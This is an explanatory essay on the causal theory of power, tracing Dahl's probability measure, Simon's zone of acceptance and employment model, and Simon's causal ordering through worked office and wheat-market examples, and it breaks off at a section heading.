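# Power as Causal Influence: Simon, March and Whether the Concept of Power Explains Anything

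## Power over people and causes between variables: the basic ideas

The causal theory of power, developed in American political science in the 1950s, holds that one person has power over another when the first person's behavior causes the second person's. Herbert Simon proposed that "A's behavior causes B's behavior" could replace "A has power over B", and his colleague James March tried to measure influence on that basis. The proposal gave a vague word a testable meaning, but it also put the word's usefulness in doubt, since a scientist with a good model of causes may not need a separate concept of power. By 1966, March had concluded that power adds little to models of how people and groups make choices. AI safety researchers now face a similar problem when they choose between measuring an AI system's power over people and estimating the effects of its actions.

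### What political scientists wanted from the word

Writers on power have never agreed on a definition. In *The Fundamental Nature of Power*, Rummel lists ten definitions, including Simon's, and hardly any two match. Baldwin recounts in *Power and International Relations* that students of international politics long treated power as something a state owned, which they measured by adding up its population, territory, wealth, armies and navies.

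According to Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), many scholars date the break with this habit to *Power and Society* (1950), by the political scientist Harold Lasswell and the philosopher Abraham Kaplan. Lasswell and Kaplan studied relations between persons, and they wanted a theory of politics that facts could prove wrong. They defined power as participation in making decisions, or more exactly as the process of affecting other people's policies with the help of severe deprivations, actual or threatened, for those who do not conform.

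They did this largely through definitions. De Grazia, in *Book Reviews* (1951), counted about 151 major definitions and 96 propositions, and thought nobody had ever stated the elements of political science better. He also thought they had become too taken with their definitions. They had promised laws about how one thing varies with another, but too often gave a classification, or a proposition such as "Ruling practices are limited by the social order", which means little more than that customs influence officials. His complaint also fits the next fifteen years, when definitions of power multiplied faster than findings about it.

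The demand that any statement about power specify its terms did last. A manager can get one of her employees to stay late on a Friday, but she cannot get him to change his religion, and she has no power over the staff of the shop next door. The *scope* of her power is the range of matters in which she affects what others do (here, working hours), and its *domain* is the set of people she affects (here, her own staff). The employee also has some power over her, by other means and in other matters. Baldwin remarks that a smile may get the boss's attention, but getting a raise may take a threat to quit.

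If power is a kind of cause, the question "How powerful is the manager?" has no answer until someone says over whom and in what matters. Jack Nagel, who developed the causal view in a 1975 book, pointed out that "X has power" sounds sensible while "X causes" is nonsense, because a cause has to be a cause of something. Baldwin quotes him with approval and adds that political power has no equivalent of money that would serve as a common unit for adding up influence over different matters and different people.

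A definition of power must also specify how much influence is enough. Lasswell and Kaplan wrote that to have power is to be taken into account in what others do. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that on this reading a farmer who sells a thousandth of a percent of the wheat supply has power, since buyers and sellers take his wheat into account. A causal account has the same problem because nearly everybody has some effect on somebody, so it needs a measure of how large the effect is.

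### Dahl's definition and its measure

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl begins with a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody thinks he has power over them. A policeman then orders traffic that would normally go straight ahead to turn, and it turns. The policeman has power because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight. Dahl's general definition makes A's power over B a matter of how far A can get B to do things that B "would not otherwise do". He uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, and he allows A and B to be groups, offices or governments as well as individuals.

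The measure, which he called *M* after the German *Macht*, is a difference between two probabilities:

$$M = P(B \text{ does } x \mid A \text{ does } w) - P(B \text{ does } x \mid A \text{ does not do } w)$$

For the manager and the employee it might come out like this:

- Probability that he stays late when she asks: 0.7
- Probability that he stays late when she does not ask: 0.3

Her power to get him to stay late by asking is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The highest value is 1, when he always stays if she asks and never otherwise. At 0, her asking does not change the probability that he stays. Below 0, she has what Dahl called negative power, as when a father's request that his son mow the lawn reliably leads the son to go swimming instead.

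The amount of power depends on the means used as well as on the people involved. Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves that chance unchanged, so Dahl's power over Jones by that means is zero. A threat to fail him raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, so *M* rises to 0.98.

Dahl acknowledged that *M* could not rank everybody. He could bring ten students to a Friday examination almost without fail, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought one could say which of them had more power only by treating the two groups and the two kinds of compliance as comparable, and whether to do that has to depend on the purpose of the research.

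Critics have also asked whether accidental influence should count as power. Suppose the manager sighs as she passes his desk, meaning nothing by it, and he stays until nine. Steven Lukes, a later theorist of power, found Dahl's definition too broad because it includes cases like this. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, replies that to "get" someone to do something already implies a purpose. That may be right about the English verb, but the measure still counts accidental influence. Dahl wrote that *M* is independent of what A intends, and the arithmetic confirms this. In 1976 Dahl revised the definition so that it started from A's preferences. The 1957 version is better for comparing power with causation, since causation doesn't require intention either.

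### Observing a request and setting one

Simon equated power with cause, but Dahl declined to, arguing that philosophers since Hume had found no accepted way to tell causes from mere associations. He therefore based his measure on observed frequencies and accepted that this makes the absence of power the same as statistical independence. An invented record of eighty weeks in the manager's office, half of them with a deadline, shows what can go wrong with this measure.

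| | Weeks she asked | Weeks she did not ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | he stayed in 27 of 30 | he stayed in 9 of 10 |
| No deadline | he stayed in 1 of 10 | he stayed in 3 of 30 |
| All weeks | he stayed in 28 of 40 | he stayed in 12 of 40 |

The bottom row gives 0.7 and 0.3, so *M* is 0.4 as before. But he stays nine times in ten in deadline weeks and one time in ten in other weeks, whether or not she asks. Her asking has no effect on whether he stays, and the two are correlated only because deadlines cause both.

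Dahl guarded against this in words, requiring that A act before B responds and that some connection exist between them. In the Jones example, he also stipulated that nothing else relevant had changed. But the formula includes none of these conditions, and they are hard to enforce in practice. Dahl, March and Nasatir had used a related measure to rank 34 United States senators by their influence on roll-call votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no record of what senators did before each vote, so they used the vote itself instead. Dahl saw the flaw and called it the problem of the chameleon. A senator who takes no position in advance, guesses which side will win and votes with it will rank near the top.

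The modern way to keep the two things apart is to write down how each variable gets its value. A *structural equation* does this. For the office, two will do:

$$\text{Ask} := f(\text{Deadline}, \text{Mood})$$

$$\text{Stay} := g(\text{Deadline}, \text{Ask}, \text{Tiredness})$$

In the first equation, the deadline and the manager's mood determine whether she asks. In the second, the deadline, her asking and the employee's tiredness determine whether he stays. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives the standard division of variables into *exogenous* and *endogenous*. Exogenous variables (here the deadline, mood and tiredness) take their values from outside the model. Through the equations, they ultimately determine the values of the endogenous variables (here asking and staying).

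An ordinary equation is symmetric, so we can solve it for any term. A structural equation, written with :=, runs only from the right-hand side to the left, and *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) stresses that the assignment sign itself expresses this asymmetry, regardless of any numerical equality between the two sides. If a fire alarm empties the building at six, he does not stay late, but we can't infer from this whether she asked him at noon.

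Setting a variable means replacing its equation with a constant. To set Ask to 1, we replace the first line with Ask := 1 and leave the second line alone. Causal modelers write this as do(Ask = 1). The deadline still acts on the employee, but it no longer affects whether the manager asks, so the spurious link disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* treats an intervention as a causal process that comes from outside in the right way and need not involve human action. A mail server that fails at random and loses her request would count as an intervention.

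The *causal effect* of asking is the difference between the two settings:

$$P(\text{Stay} \mid do(\text{Ask}=1)) - P(\text{Stay} \mid do(\text{Ask}=0))$$

He would have stayed in about forty of the eighty weeks in the table whether she had asked every week or never asked. The causal effect of her asking is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, whereas Dahl's *M* is 0.4. If she had tossed a coin each week to decide whether to ask, deadlines would have been about as common in the weeks she asked as in the weeks she didn't, and over enough weeks the two measures would agree. Dahl's *M* is a causal effect when something like a coin toss determines A's behavior, but people with power seldom decide when to use it that way.

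### One Friday, and what would have happened otherwise

A causal effect describes how a kind of action tends to work, but we often want to know about a single occasion, such as whether he stayed last Friday because she asked. The *but-for test* counts her request as a cause if he would not have stayed without it. Suppose he stays whenever there is a deadline or she asks, and otherwise leaves. If there are deadlines in half the weeks, asking has a causal effect of 0.5. But last Friday there was a deadline, so he would have stayed anyway. Her request therefore fails the test on that occasion, even though her requests in general make a large difference to whether he stays.

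Dahl's phrase "would not otherwise do" is the same test in ordinary English. Bachrach and Baratz apply it to an armed sentry who shouts at a stranger to halt. The stranger halts, but he is a trained soldier who obeys sentries as a matter of principle and would have halted even if the sentry had carried no gun. They conclude that the sentry exercised no power, because the threat made no difference. This conclusion holds if one removes only the gun from the scene, but it is less clear if one removes the order, since the soldier would then presumably have kept walking.

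The *default baseline* is what would have happened without the party whose influence is in question. For senators, Dahl distinguished working for a bill, working against it and doing nothing, and he measured each kind of effort against doing nothing. Suppose a manager draws lots each week to decide whether to ask an employee to stay late, say nothing or send him home at five, and the employee stays late with probability 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Compared with saying nothing, asking raises the probability by 0.4 and sending him home lowers it by 0.2. Dahl's combined measure adds the sizes of these two effects to get 0.6, and the probability for the silent weeks cancels out. He found this convenient because a roll call doesn't record a senator doing nothing. But the combined figure cannot show how much of the 0.6 comes from asking and how much from sending the employee home.

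"Without the manager" can mean that she stays silent, but it can also mean that her post is empty or that someone else holds it. If any replacement would have asked just as often and met with the same response, she personally adds nothing, while her office still adds 0.4. Both figures are correct, but they measure the influence of different actors, and no amount of data can determine which one to use.

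### Power that nobody uses

The discussion so far has covered effects that occur when somebody acts, but people also call the manager powerful because she could dismiss the employee, even if she has never threatened to. Rummel defines power in general as the capacity to produce effects, and explicitly distinguishes this from producing them, since other powers may block the effects. Baldwin allows the power relation to be either actual or potential. Dahl's definition includes the word "can", but his measure requires cases in which A acts, so a record without threats can't be used to calculate how often a response follows a threat.

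Structural equations handle unused power better. If the model has a variable for threatening dismissal, one can set it to 1 and work out what the employee would do, even though it has been 0 every week for ten years. An unused ability is then represented as the effect of an intervention that nobody has made. The answer is only as good as the equation, which has to include the employee's circumstances, because a threat of dismissal has no effect on someone with a better job offer. Bachrach and Baratz describe a congressman who ignores the president's threat to campaign against him because he thinks the president's opposition would win him votes. Baldwin compares the mistake of treating resources as power itself to admiring a great bridge hand when the game is poker.

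Compliance can also be misleading evidence of power. If the manager asks only for things she expects the employee to accept, he will agree every time, but this may be more because he influences what she asks than because she influences what he does. Bachrach and Baratz make this point about a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass.

Nagel, as Baldwin reports, gave three reasons for treating power as causation: the two ideas closely resemble each other, causal definitions are less likely to produce tautologies, and students of power can borrow methods developed for studying causes in general. But if power is a kind of cause, those methods may leave the concept of power with nothing to explain. The equations for the office give the effects of a request, of a threat never made and of putting a different manager in the same job, without using the word "power".

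## Simon on authority as accepted orders, 1947 to 1951

The equations for the office describe how the employee responds to a request, but they don't explain why he lets the manager decide how he spends his evening. Simon worked on that problem before he wrote about power in general. He was studying city departments and other public offices, where most of what happens depends on people carrying out other people's decisions. He concluded that authority depends on the subordinate accepting it, and in 1951 he published a small mathematical model of why a reasonable person would.

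### Barnard's zone of indifference

Simon took the idea of authority as accepted orders from Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, whose book *The Functions of the Executive* appeared in 1938. Barnard held that authority comes from the consent of the people who receive orders. He defined it as the character of a communication that members of an organization accept, as Isomura (2021) explains in *The Theory of Authority and Communication*. By this definition, an order that everybody ignores has no authority, whatever the rank of the person who gave it.

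Barnard also listed conditions for acceptance. As *Authority Revisited* gives them, the subordinate has to understand the order, regard it as consistent with the organization's purposes and his own interests, and be able to carry it out. Barnard didn't think people checked every order against this list. He divided orders into three classes, which The Business Professor's *Acceptance Theory of Authority* calls unacceptable, borderline and acceptable. The *zone of indifference* contains the orders a person accepts without question. Filing the invoices before answering the mail is probably inside an employee's zone, working on a Saturday is near the edge and falsifying the accounts is well outside.

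*Authority Revisited* objects that people obey many orders automatically, out of respect for authority, without genuinely accepting the manager who gives them. This objection seems fair to the list of conditions but is weaker against the zone, since obeying without thinking is more or less what Barnard meant by indifference.

### Following a decision without judging it

Simon first published *Administrative Behavior* in 1947. In the fourth edition (1997), he thanks Barnard for a major influence on his thinking and for carefully reviewing an early version. He changed Barnard's term to *zone of acceptance* and made the idea more exact. Simon (1946) had already given his definition in *The Proverbs of Administration*, where he wrote that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets another person's decision guide his behavior "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits of that decision".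 His example is a fireman whose officers decide whether he uses a two-inch hose or an extinguisher and pass the decision down as a command.

Suppose instead that the officer explains why water is dangerous on an electrical fire, and the fireman agrees. Then the officer has persuaded him, and he would pick up the extinguisher without an order. Under authority, he picks it up because the officer said so, even if he has no opinion about it or thinks the officer is wrong. "Acceptance" is a better word than "indifference" because people often mind an order and follow it anyway.

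It is harder to separate authority from coercion. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* does so by motive. A coerced person complies to avoid a penalty, while a person under authority complies because he thinks the other has a right to expect it. There is a practical test, which is whether he still complies when nobody can check. Someone who has accepted authority should, and so should someone who has been won over by argument, but a person who is only afraid of the penalty has no reason to. (Physical force is different again, because a prisoner whom guards drag to a cell makes no choice at all.)

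Simon's definition has no such condition about motives. A man who hands his wallet to a robber also lets another person's decision guide him, whatever he thinks of its merits. Simon didn't want to exclude penalties from authority either. Understanding Society's *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) notes that he took formal authority to depend on the power to hire and fire, and treated loyalty and training as further ways of influencing staff. The employee differs from the robber's victim mainly in having a standing arrangement that covers many orders he hasn't heard yet.

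Authority in this sense is narrower than influence. In *Administrative Behavior* Simon compares a major with a machine gunner. The gunner does the fighting, but the major probably has more effect on the battle than any single gunner, because he decides where the gunners will stand and what their objective will be. Simon writes of "influencing" staff rather than "directing" them because giving orders is only one way to influence them.

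The zone can also differ depending on who gives the order. Simon gives the example of an officer who follows the accounting department's rules for requisitions, although the accountants are not his bosses and could not tell him how to do the rest of his job. He accepts their decisions on requisitions partly because they know more about them. Penalties and loyalty can also widen the zone, as can pay, which is the subject of Simon's 1951 model.

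### Buying an act or buying the right to choose one

In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) asked when two rational people would prefer an employment contract to an ordinary sale, and what limits they would put on the employer's authority. 鵜野 (2020) sets out the model step by step in a Japanese review, *雇用契約は売買契約とどう違うのか* ("How does an employment contract differ from a sales contract?").

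A worker W can perform various acts *x* for a boss B. An act includes the task, the hours and the pace. In a sales contract, W promises one particular act for a price. In an employment contract, W accepts a wage *w* and lets B pick the act later from an agreed set *X*, called the zone of acceptance. W cares a good deal which act B picks, whereas a shopkeeper doesn't care what a customer does with a hammer after buying it.

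Each side's satisfaction has one part that depends on the act and one that depends on the wage:

$$S_B = F_B(x) - a_B w \qquad\qquad S_W = F_W(x) + a_W w$$

*F_B* is what the act is worth to the boss. *F_W* is zero or negative, because work is a burden. The positive numbers *a_B* and *a_W* say how much each of them cares about money. Zero satisfaction is what each would have with no contract, so neither signs for less than that. If we multiply the first equation by *a_W* and the second by *a_B* and add them, the wage cancels:

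$$T(x) = a_W F_B(x) + a_B F_W(x)$$

*T* is the joint surplus. If another act has a higher *T* than the one in the contract, the employer and worker can switch to it and adjust the wage so that both gain. Under certainty, then, they should find the act with the highest *T*, name it in a sales contract and bargain only over the wage, *w*, with no need for authority.

Now suppose they don't yet know what each act will be worth. They can name the act that looks best on average, or they can agree on a set *X* and let B choose from it once B knows more. Say the manager runs a shop where half of all days are busy with customers and the other half bring a delivery, and nobody knows in advance which kind a day will be. One unit of wage is worth one unit of satisfaction to each of them.

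| Act | Worth to her on a busy day | Worth to her on a delivery day | Cost to him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Serve at the counter | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 2. Unload the van | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 3. Work a double shift | 12 | 12 | 8 |

Leave out the double shift for the moment.

- **Name act 1 in advance:** it is worth 7 on average and costs 1, so the surplus is 6. Naming act 2 gives only 5.
- **Let her choose each morning:** she picks the counter on busy days (10 − 1 = 9) and the van on delivery days (10 − 2 = 8), so the surplus averages 8.5.

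Both the worker and the employer can share in the gain. If he sells her act 1 for a wage of 4, each ends up with 3. If he accepts her authority over acts 1 and 2 for a wage of 5, he averages 3.5 and she averages 5.

The improvement of 2.5 comes entirely from the days when she switches him to the van. Those are half of all days, and on each of them she gains 6 and he loses 1, so the average gain is ½ × (6 − 1). Without uncertainty, they would gain nothing by waiting. If the acts were worth 7.2 and 6.8 to her instead of 10 and 4, she would still send him to the van on delivery days, gaining 0.4 while he lost 1. The surplus would fall from 6 to 5.7, so they would do better to name the counter in the contract. Simon proved more generally that if the worker minds two acts equally, and their values to the boss are independent and normally distributed, the advantage of authority grows with the uncertainty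 of either value.

### Why the zone needs a limit

If the double shift is put back in the zone, she orders it every day, because it is worth 12 to her on every kind of day, and the surplus drops to 12 − 8 = 4. That is worse than naming the counter in advance. At a wage of 5 he would be at 5 − 8 = −3, so he would not sign. He could hold out for a wage above 8, but the two of them would still have only 4 to divide. A zone without the double shift gives them 8.5, so they should exclude it.

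The manager ignores the worker's cost of 8 because, once they have settled the wage, nothing in the contract makes her count it. Economists call this moral hazard, and *Use and Abuse of Authority* (Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt 2012) credits Simon with first pointing out that an employer's flexibility creates this problem. Simon saw that the manager might profit from taking workers' costs into account, because workers who trusted her to do so would accept lower wages when their contracts came up for renewal. In the example, a manager who maximized the joint surplus would never order the double shift, so the zone would need no limit. Simon called this behavior rational in the long run and the selfish choice rational in the short run.

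Real contracts mix several arrangements, and Simon extended the model to cover this. The two sides do better to write a term into the contract when they disagree sharply about it or when there is little uncertainty about what is best. Otherwise they do better to let whoever loses more from a bad choice decide. For example, the contract might fix the hours, the manager might decide the order of tasks, and the employee might decide when to take his break.

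The comparison is arguably unfair to sales contracts. A contract that said "counter on busy days, van on delivery days" would also yield 8.5, without giving either party authority over the other. Simon acknowledged that there were many ways to choose the act later, and thought that letting the boss choose was one of the simplest. The case for authority therefore depends on how hard it is to list every kind of day beforehand. A debate on the blog Organizations and Markets, *Coase and Simon Got It Right, Alchian and Demsetz Got It Wrong* (2006), concerns the same issue. One contributor argues that theories of the firm in which the parties settle everything in advance have no room for authority. Where contracts have gaps, somebody must have the right to fill them, and he equates that right with Simon's zone.

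### Who has power over whom

If authority exists only while the employee accepts it, one could argue that he is the one with the power. The Business Professor describes authority on Barnard's theory as flowing from the bottom to the top. A structural equation for the shop makes it easier to see what is right about this:

$$\text{Act} := \begin{cases} \text{Order} & \text{if the order is in } X \\ \text{Refuse} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

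Inside the zone, the manager's power is as large as it could be. The employee serves customers if her order is "counter" and unloads if it is "van". He does not influence the order in return. If he hurts his back and can't lift anything, the order she gave an hour earlier stays the same. Simon soon built this kind of asymmetry into his definition of causal ordering. But *X* is a variable too, and the employee helps determine it. If he had not ruled out the double shift, she would order it every day. His refusal changes what she does, so by the but-for test he also has power over her.

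These two facts are compatible because their powers differ in scope. He affects which orders she can usefully give, and she affects which of them he carries out on a given day. *The Concept of Authority* uses Simon's zone in much this way, to reconcile Barnard's claim that authority rests on consent with the fact that superiors have the last word. Inside the zone, a subordinate reasons from what the manager wants done, whereas at its boundary he reasons from whether the job is worth having on these terms.

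A worker's say over which orders he will accept depends on what happens if he quits. Econlib (2015) published an exchange on whether a worker's threat to quit matches a boss's threat to fire. A critic of employers says that a worker who threatened to quit unless she could start half an hour later might be laughed out of the company. The reply is that employers seldom threaten anyone, and that most workplaces are used to requests to come in late. Both claims could be true, but neither shows who would lose more if the job ended. *Interpersonal Power* describes a theory by the sociologist Richard Emerson that addresses this question. Emerson argues that A's power over B grows with B's dependence on A, which is greater the more B wants what A controls and the fewer other places B can get it.

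In Simon's model, an employee's dependence on his job can lower his pay without widening the zone. Suppose he has no savings and no other offers, so that losing this job would put him at −5 instead of 0. He would now sign for the double shift at a wage of 5, which leaves him at −3 and the manager at 7. But she does better by dropping the double shift and cutting the wage to 1, which leaves him at −0.5 and her at 9. A wage floor can change this. With a legal minimum of 5, she gets 5 without the double shift and 7 with it, so she insists on it and he accepts. If people with few alternatives tend to have both low pay and a wide zone, as seems likely, the simple version of the model is missing something.

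Simon's model also leaves out what happens after the contract is signed. It assumes that the worker performs any act in *X* that the boss picks. In CORE Econ's *The labor discipline model*, a worker called Celia decides whether to work or shirk. If her employer catches her shirking, she loses the job and falls back on her next best option. She obeys because she might be caught and has something to lose, which looks more like coercion than acceptance if the test is whether obedience depends on someone being able to check.

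Simon can reasonably answer part of this. He defines authority by what guides the employee's choice, so a frightened employee who does whatever the manager says has still accepted her authority, and fear is not a counterexample. He could add that fear is a poor explanation of how organizations get good work out of people. In *Organizations and Markets*, Simon (1991) complained that economists who explained firms through opportunism and unequal information had neglected authority, coordination and identification (employees taking on the organization's goals as their own). He had conceded in 1951 that the model left out morale, and that its most serious limitation was assuming that both sides rationally maximize their own satisfaction.

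The answer gives up something Barnard wanted. If people can accept orders out of fear, then an employee's acceptance of orders is evidence that the manager has power over him, but not much evidence that he consents to that power in any sense that would justify her using it.

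## Simon's causal ordering and power as a one-way relation, 1952 to 1953

In the shop, the manager's order determines what the employee does, but what he does has no effect on the order she gave. Simon wanted a definition of power that captured this one-way relation, so he needed a way to tell which of two related things is the cause. He found one in econometrics. According to *Herbert Simon's Causality*, he had been working with the Cowles Commission, a group of economists in Chicago trying to separate causes from correlations in economic data. He published his method in two papers, *On the Definition of the Causal Relation* (1952), which deals with sentences connected by laws, and *Causal Ordering and Identifiability* (1953), which deals with equations. In *Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power* (1953), he applied the same idea of cause to politics.

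### Solving for the causes first

A law by itself doesn't show which way causation runs. "If the van comes, he unloads it" is logically equivalent to "If he doesn't unload it, the van hasn't come", but refusing to unload the van doesn't stop it from coming. An ordinary equation doesn't show the direction either, since we can solve it for any of its terms. Simon looked for the direction in the whole set of equations rather than in any single one.

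Druzdzel and Simon (1993) explain the procedure in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*. It starts from a *self-contained* set of equations, which has as many equations as variables. In addition, any group of equations we pick from the set must contain at least as many variables as equations. This second condition excludes sets in which, say, two equations compete to fix the rainfall while nothing fixes the price. A *minimal self-contained subset* is a self-contained group of equations with no smaller self-contained group inside it. To find the *causal ordering*:

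1. Find the minimal self-contained subsets and solve them.
2. Put the values into the remaining equations.
3. Look for minimal self-contained subsets among the equations that are left, and repeat until none remain.

When we put the value of an earlier variable into a later subset, that variable is a direct cause of the variables we solve for there.

Simon's own example runs from the weather to the wheat crop to the price of wheat. With some invented numbers, let *W* be the inches of rain in the growing season, *Q* the crop in millions of bushels and *P* the price in dollars per bushel:

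$$W = 20$$

$$Q - 5W = 0$$

$$P + 0.05Q = 9$$

The rain equation contains only one variable, so it is a minimal self-contained subset, and *W* is 20. The rain and crop equations together are also self-contained, since they are two equations in two variables, but they aren't minimal because they contain the rain equation. Putting 20 into the crop equation leaves one unknown, and the crop is 100. Putting 100 into the demand equation gives a price of 4 dollars. Rain therefore comes before the crop in the causal ordering, and the crop comes before the price.

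All we need for this is a record of which variables appear in which equations:

| | Rain | Crop | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain equation | yes | | |
| Crop equation | yes | yes | |
| Demand equation | | yes | yes |

Rain doesn't appear in the demand equation, so it affects the price only through the crop. The ordering would be the same if an inch of rain added 3 million bushels instead of 5, or if rain ruined the crop. For this reason, Druzdzel and Simon call causal ordering qualitative. The size of rain's effect depends on the coefficients. Each extra inch adds 5 million bushels, and each extra million bushels takes 5 cents off the price, so an inch of rain lowers the price by 25 cents. The "identifiability" in Simon's title refers to whether such coefficients could be determined from data.

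Some variables have no order between them. Suppose farmers can store grain. At a price of 4 dollars they sell exactly the year's crop. For every dollar above that they sell an extra 10 million bushels from their barns, and for every dollar below it they hold back 10 million. If *S* is the amount they sell, the rain and crop equations stay as they were and two others complete the set:

$$S - Q - 10P = -40$$

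$$P + 0.05S = 9$$

We solve for the rain and the crop as before. The two remaining equations both contain *S* and *P*, so we can't solve either alone. Together they form a minimal self-contained subset, and solving them gives 100 million bushels sold at 4 dollars. The rain and the crop still come before sales and the price, but neither sales nor the price comes before the other. This seems right, because a higher price brings grain out of the barns and more grain on the market brings the price down. In a dry year with a crop of 60 million bushels, the farmers would sell about 73 million at about 5.33 dollars.

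Two people's behavior can be mutually dependent, as sales and price are. If two neighbors each set the volume of their music according to the other's, we have to solve for both volumes at once. The causal ordering then gives neither neighbor priority, although each clearly affects the other. Later writers had to work out the algebra of mutual influence separately.

### Which equations to use

The procedure can fail if somebody rearranges the equations. Go back to the three equations without storage, add the rain equation to the demand equation, and use the sum in place of the rain equation:

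$$W + 0.05Q + P = 29$$

The solution is still 20 inches, 100 million bushels and 4 dollars. But now no equation has only one variable, and any two equations together contain all three variables. We have to solve all three equations at once, so the ordering has disappeared, although nothing about rain, wheat or buyers has changed.

To avoid this, Simon required the equations to be structural. Druzdzel and Simon explain that each one has to describe a single mechanism. The crop equation describes how wheat grows and the demand equation describes how buyers respond to a harvest, while the new sum doesn't describe any one process. They add that whether an equation is structural depends on what it means, so there is no formal test for it.

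Sometimes a mechanism is visible. Druzdzel and Simon point out that one can expose a car's clutch and touch the plates that connect the engine to the wheels. Social scientists can seldom observe a mechanism so directly, and have to rely on theories, known rules such as tax schedules, and general principles such as "no action without communication". This last principle is useful for studying power. If the manager's wishes have never reached the employee in any form, they don't belong in the equation for his behavior, even if he always happens to do what she would have liked. Dahl's later requirement of some connection between A and B has much the same purpose.

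We can use structural equations to work out the effects of an intervention. Druzdzel and Simon give a model with three variables: the percentage of drunk drivers on the road, the frequency of accidents, and the proportion of people in those accidents who die. Drinking affects accidents, and accidents affect deaths. To represent a law that makes seat belts compulsory, they add a variable for belt use to the equation for deaths and leave the other two equations alone. The law therefore changes the death rate without changing how much people drink or how often they crash.

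The conclusion about crashes depends on the modelers' assumption that belts don't belong in the accident equation. If belts made drivers careless, they would belong there too, and Druzdzel and Simon acknowledge that they might then have changed the equation. Their method correctly works out the consequences of an assumption about mechanisms, but it doesn't provide evidence for the assumption.

The wheat model shows how interventions give the ordering a meaning, since changing the rain changes the price but not the other way round. A drought that reduces the rain to 12 inches also reduces the crop to 60 million bushels and raises the price to 6 dollars. If the government set the same price by decree, we would replace the demand equation with *P* = 6, and the rain would still be 20 inches and the crop 100 million bushels.

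Correlation can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions. Druzdzel and Simon use the example of a barometer and the weather. We can predict one from the other without knowing which is the cause, but we need to know that before we try to improve the weather by moving the barometer's needle. They make a similar point about a government that bans foods high in cholesterol because people who eat them have more heart disease. The ban would presumably change what people eat, but the correlation alone doesn't show whether it would prevent heart disease.

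Knowing which event came first doesn't establish which caused the other, either. A barometer often falls before a storm arrives, but it doesn't cause the storm. The procedure for finding a causal ordering doesn't use dates. In the wheat example the causes happen to come first, but two things that happen together can also have a causal order, as when a driver presses a pedal and the pedal goes down. *Herbert Simon’s Causality* presents this as an advantage over theories that define a cause as something earlier than its effect, which have trouble with causes that act at the same time as their effects.

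### The same law with the causes reversed

When the government fixes the price at 6 dollars, buyers don't start liking wheat any more or less than they did. According to the law of demand in the example, they want 60 million bushels at that price. If farmers have grown 100 million, somebody else has to buy or store the other 40 million. So the law still holds, as long as we now read *Q* in it as the amount people buy, which is no longer the whole crop:

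| | What comes from outside | What the law of demand then determines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free market, no storage | Amount for sale: 100 million bushels | Price: 4 dollars |
| Government price | Price: 6 dollars | Amount people buy: 60 million bushels |

In the free market, the quantity causes the price, but when the government sets the price, the price causes the quantity. The demand equation is the same in both cases, so its causal direction comes from the rest of the system, in particular from which variable is exogenous.

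Druzdzel and Simon say that which variables count as exogenous depends on where one draws the system's boundary and on what one can manipulate within it. Weather is exogenous in a model of crops and market prices. A variable that is exogenous in one model may have causes in a larger one. The causal ordering is therefore a relation between variables in a model, and Simon explicitly defined it for models rather than for the world directly. Its accuracy is limited by the knowledge used to build the model.

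Simon also dealt with old doubts about causation this way. Druzdzel and Simon recall that Hume argued that nobody can observe a causal connection, and that Bertrand Russell called causality a relic of a bygone age, though Russell later retreated from this view. Simon's definition requires equations for mechanisms that people can investigate, and the direction of causation follows from how the equations fit together, so nobody has to observe a connection between rain and wheat. Four years later, Dahl still thought Hume's problem was serious enough to keep him from equating power with cause.

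The same reversal can happen between people. Ann and Ben share a car and always leave work together, so that

$$\text{Ann's leaving time} - \text{Ben's leaving time} = 0$$

Nobody could tell from this equation whether Ann decides when Ben goes home or Ben decides when Ann does. If Ann's boss sets her hours and Ben waits for her, her leaving time determines his. If Ben has to collect a child at five and Ann fits in with him, his leaving time determines hers. Which of them follows the other may even change from day to day. A record of when they left would look the same in all these cases, so a sociologist studying who influences whom would have to find out what determines each person's leaving time.

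### Why resources are not power

Simon called his paper on political power "a series of footnotes" to Lasswell and Kaplan's analysis, a phrase Baldwin quotes. Lasswell and Kaplan had warned that power can rest on various bases, each effective over a different range of matters, and that writers who overlooked this had distorted the idea of power. Simon also held that one should not infer a person's power from their resources.

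One reason is that the inference easily becomes circular. Suppose a researcher measures the power of a town's residents by their wealth and then reports that the rich run the town. She couldn't have found anything else, since a poor person with great influence over the council would still score low on her measure. To test whether wealth brings power, she has to measure the two separately, for example by checking whether the council's decisions change when the rich residents' demands change.

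Another reason is that a resource has different effects in different situations. Baldwin discusses why states with large resources so often fail to get their way, a puzzle he calls the paradox of unrealized power. He prefers to blame analysts for assuming that resources which help with one task would help with another, rather than blame the states for lacking the skill or will to use what they have. Aircraft with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack but were no help in rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American ship, at short notice. He adds that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would be sure to lose.

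Causal models can represent this easily. The manager's control of the work schedule is a variable in the equation for whether the employee stays late, but probably not in the equation for how he votes. If he resents her using the schedule to pressure him, her control may appear with a negative sign in a third equation, such as the one for whether he recommends the shop to his friends.

Even what counts as a resource changes over time. Baldwin notes that neither oil nor uranium was a source of power before anyone had a use for it. Dahl called the base of a person's power inert, and held that it affects no one until the person uses it.

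Resources are still useful as evidence. Baldwin accepts that money, time, information and a reputation for carrying out threats help in many more situations than two-headed goats do. If all we knew about two people was that one was rich, we could reasonably guess that the rich one had more influence over most things. But this is a guess about causes, and we should drop it when we learn who changes whose behavior.

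### Replacing "has power over" with "causes the behavior of"

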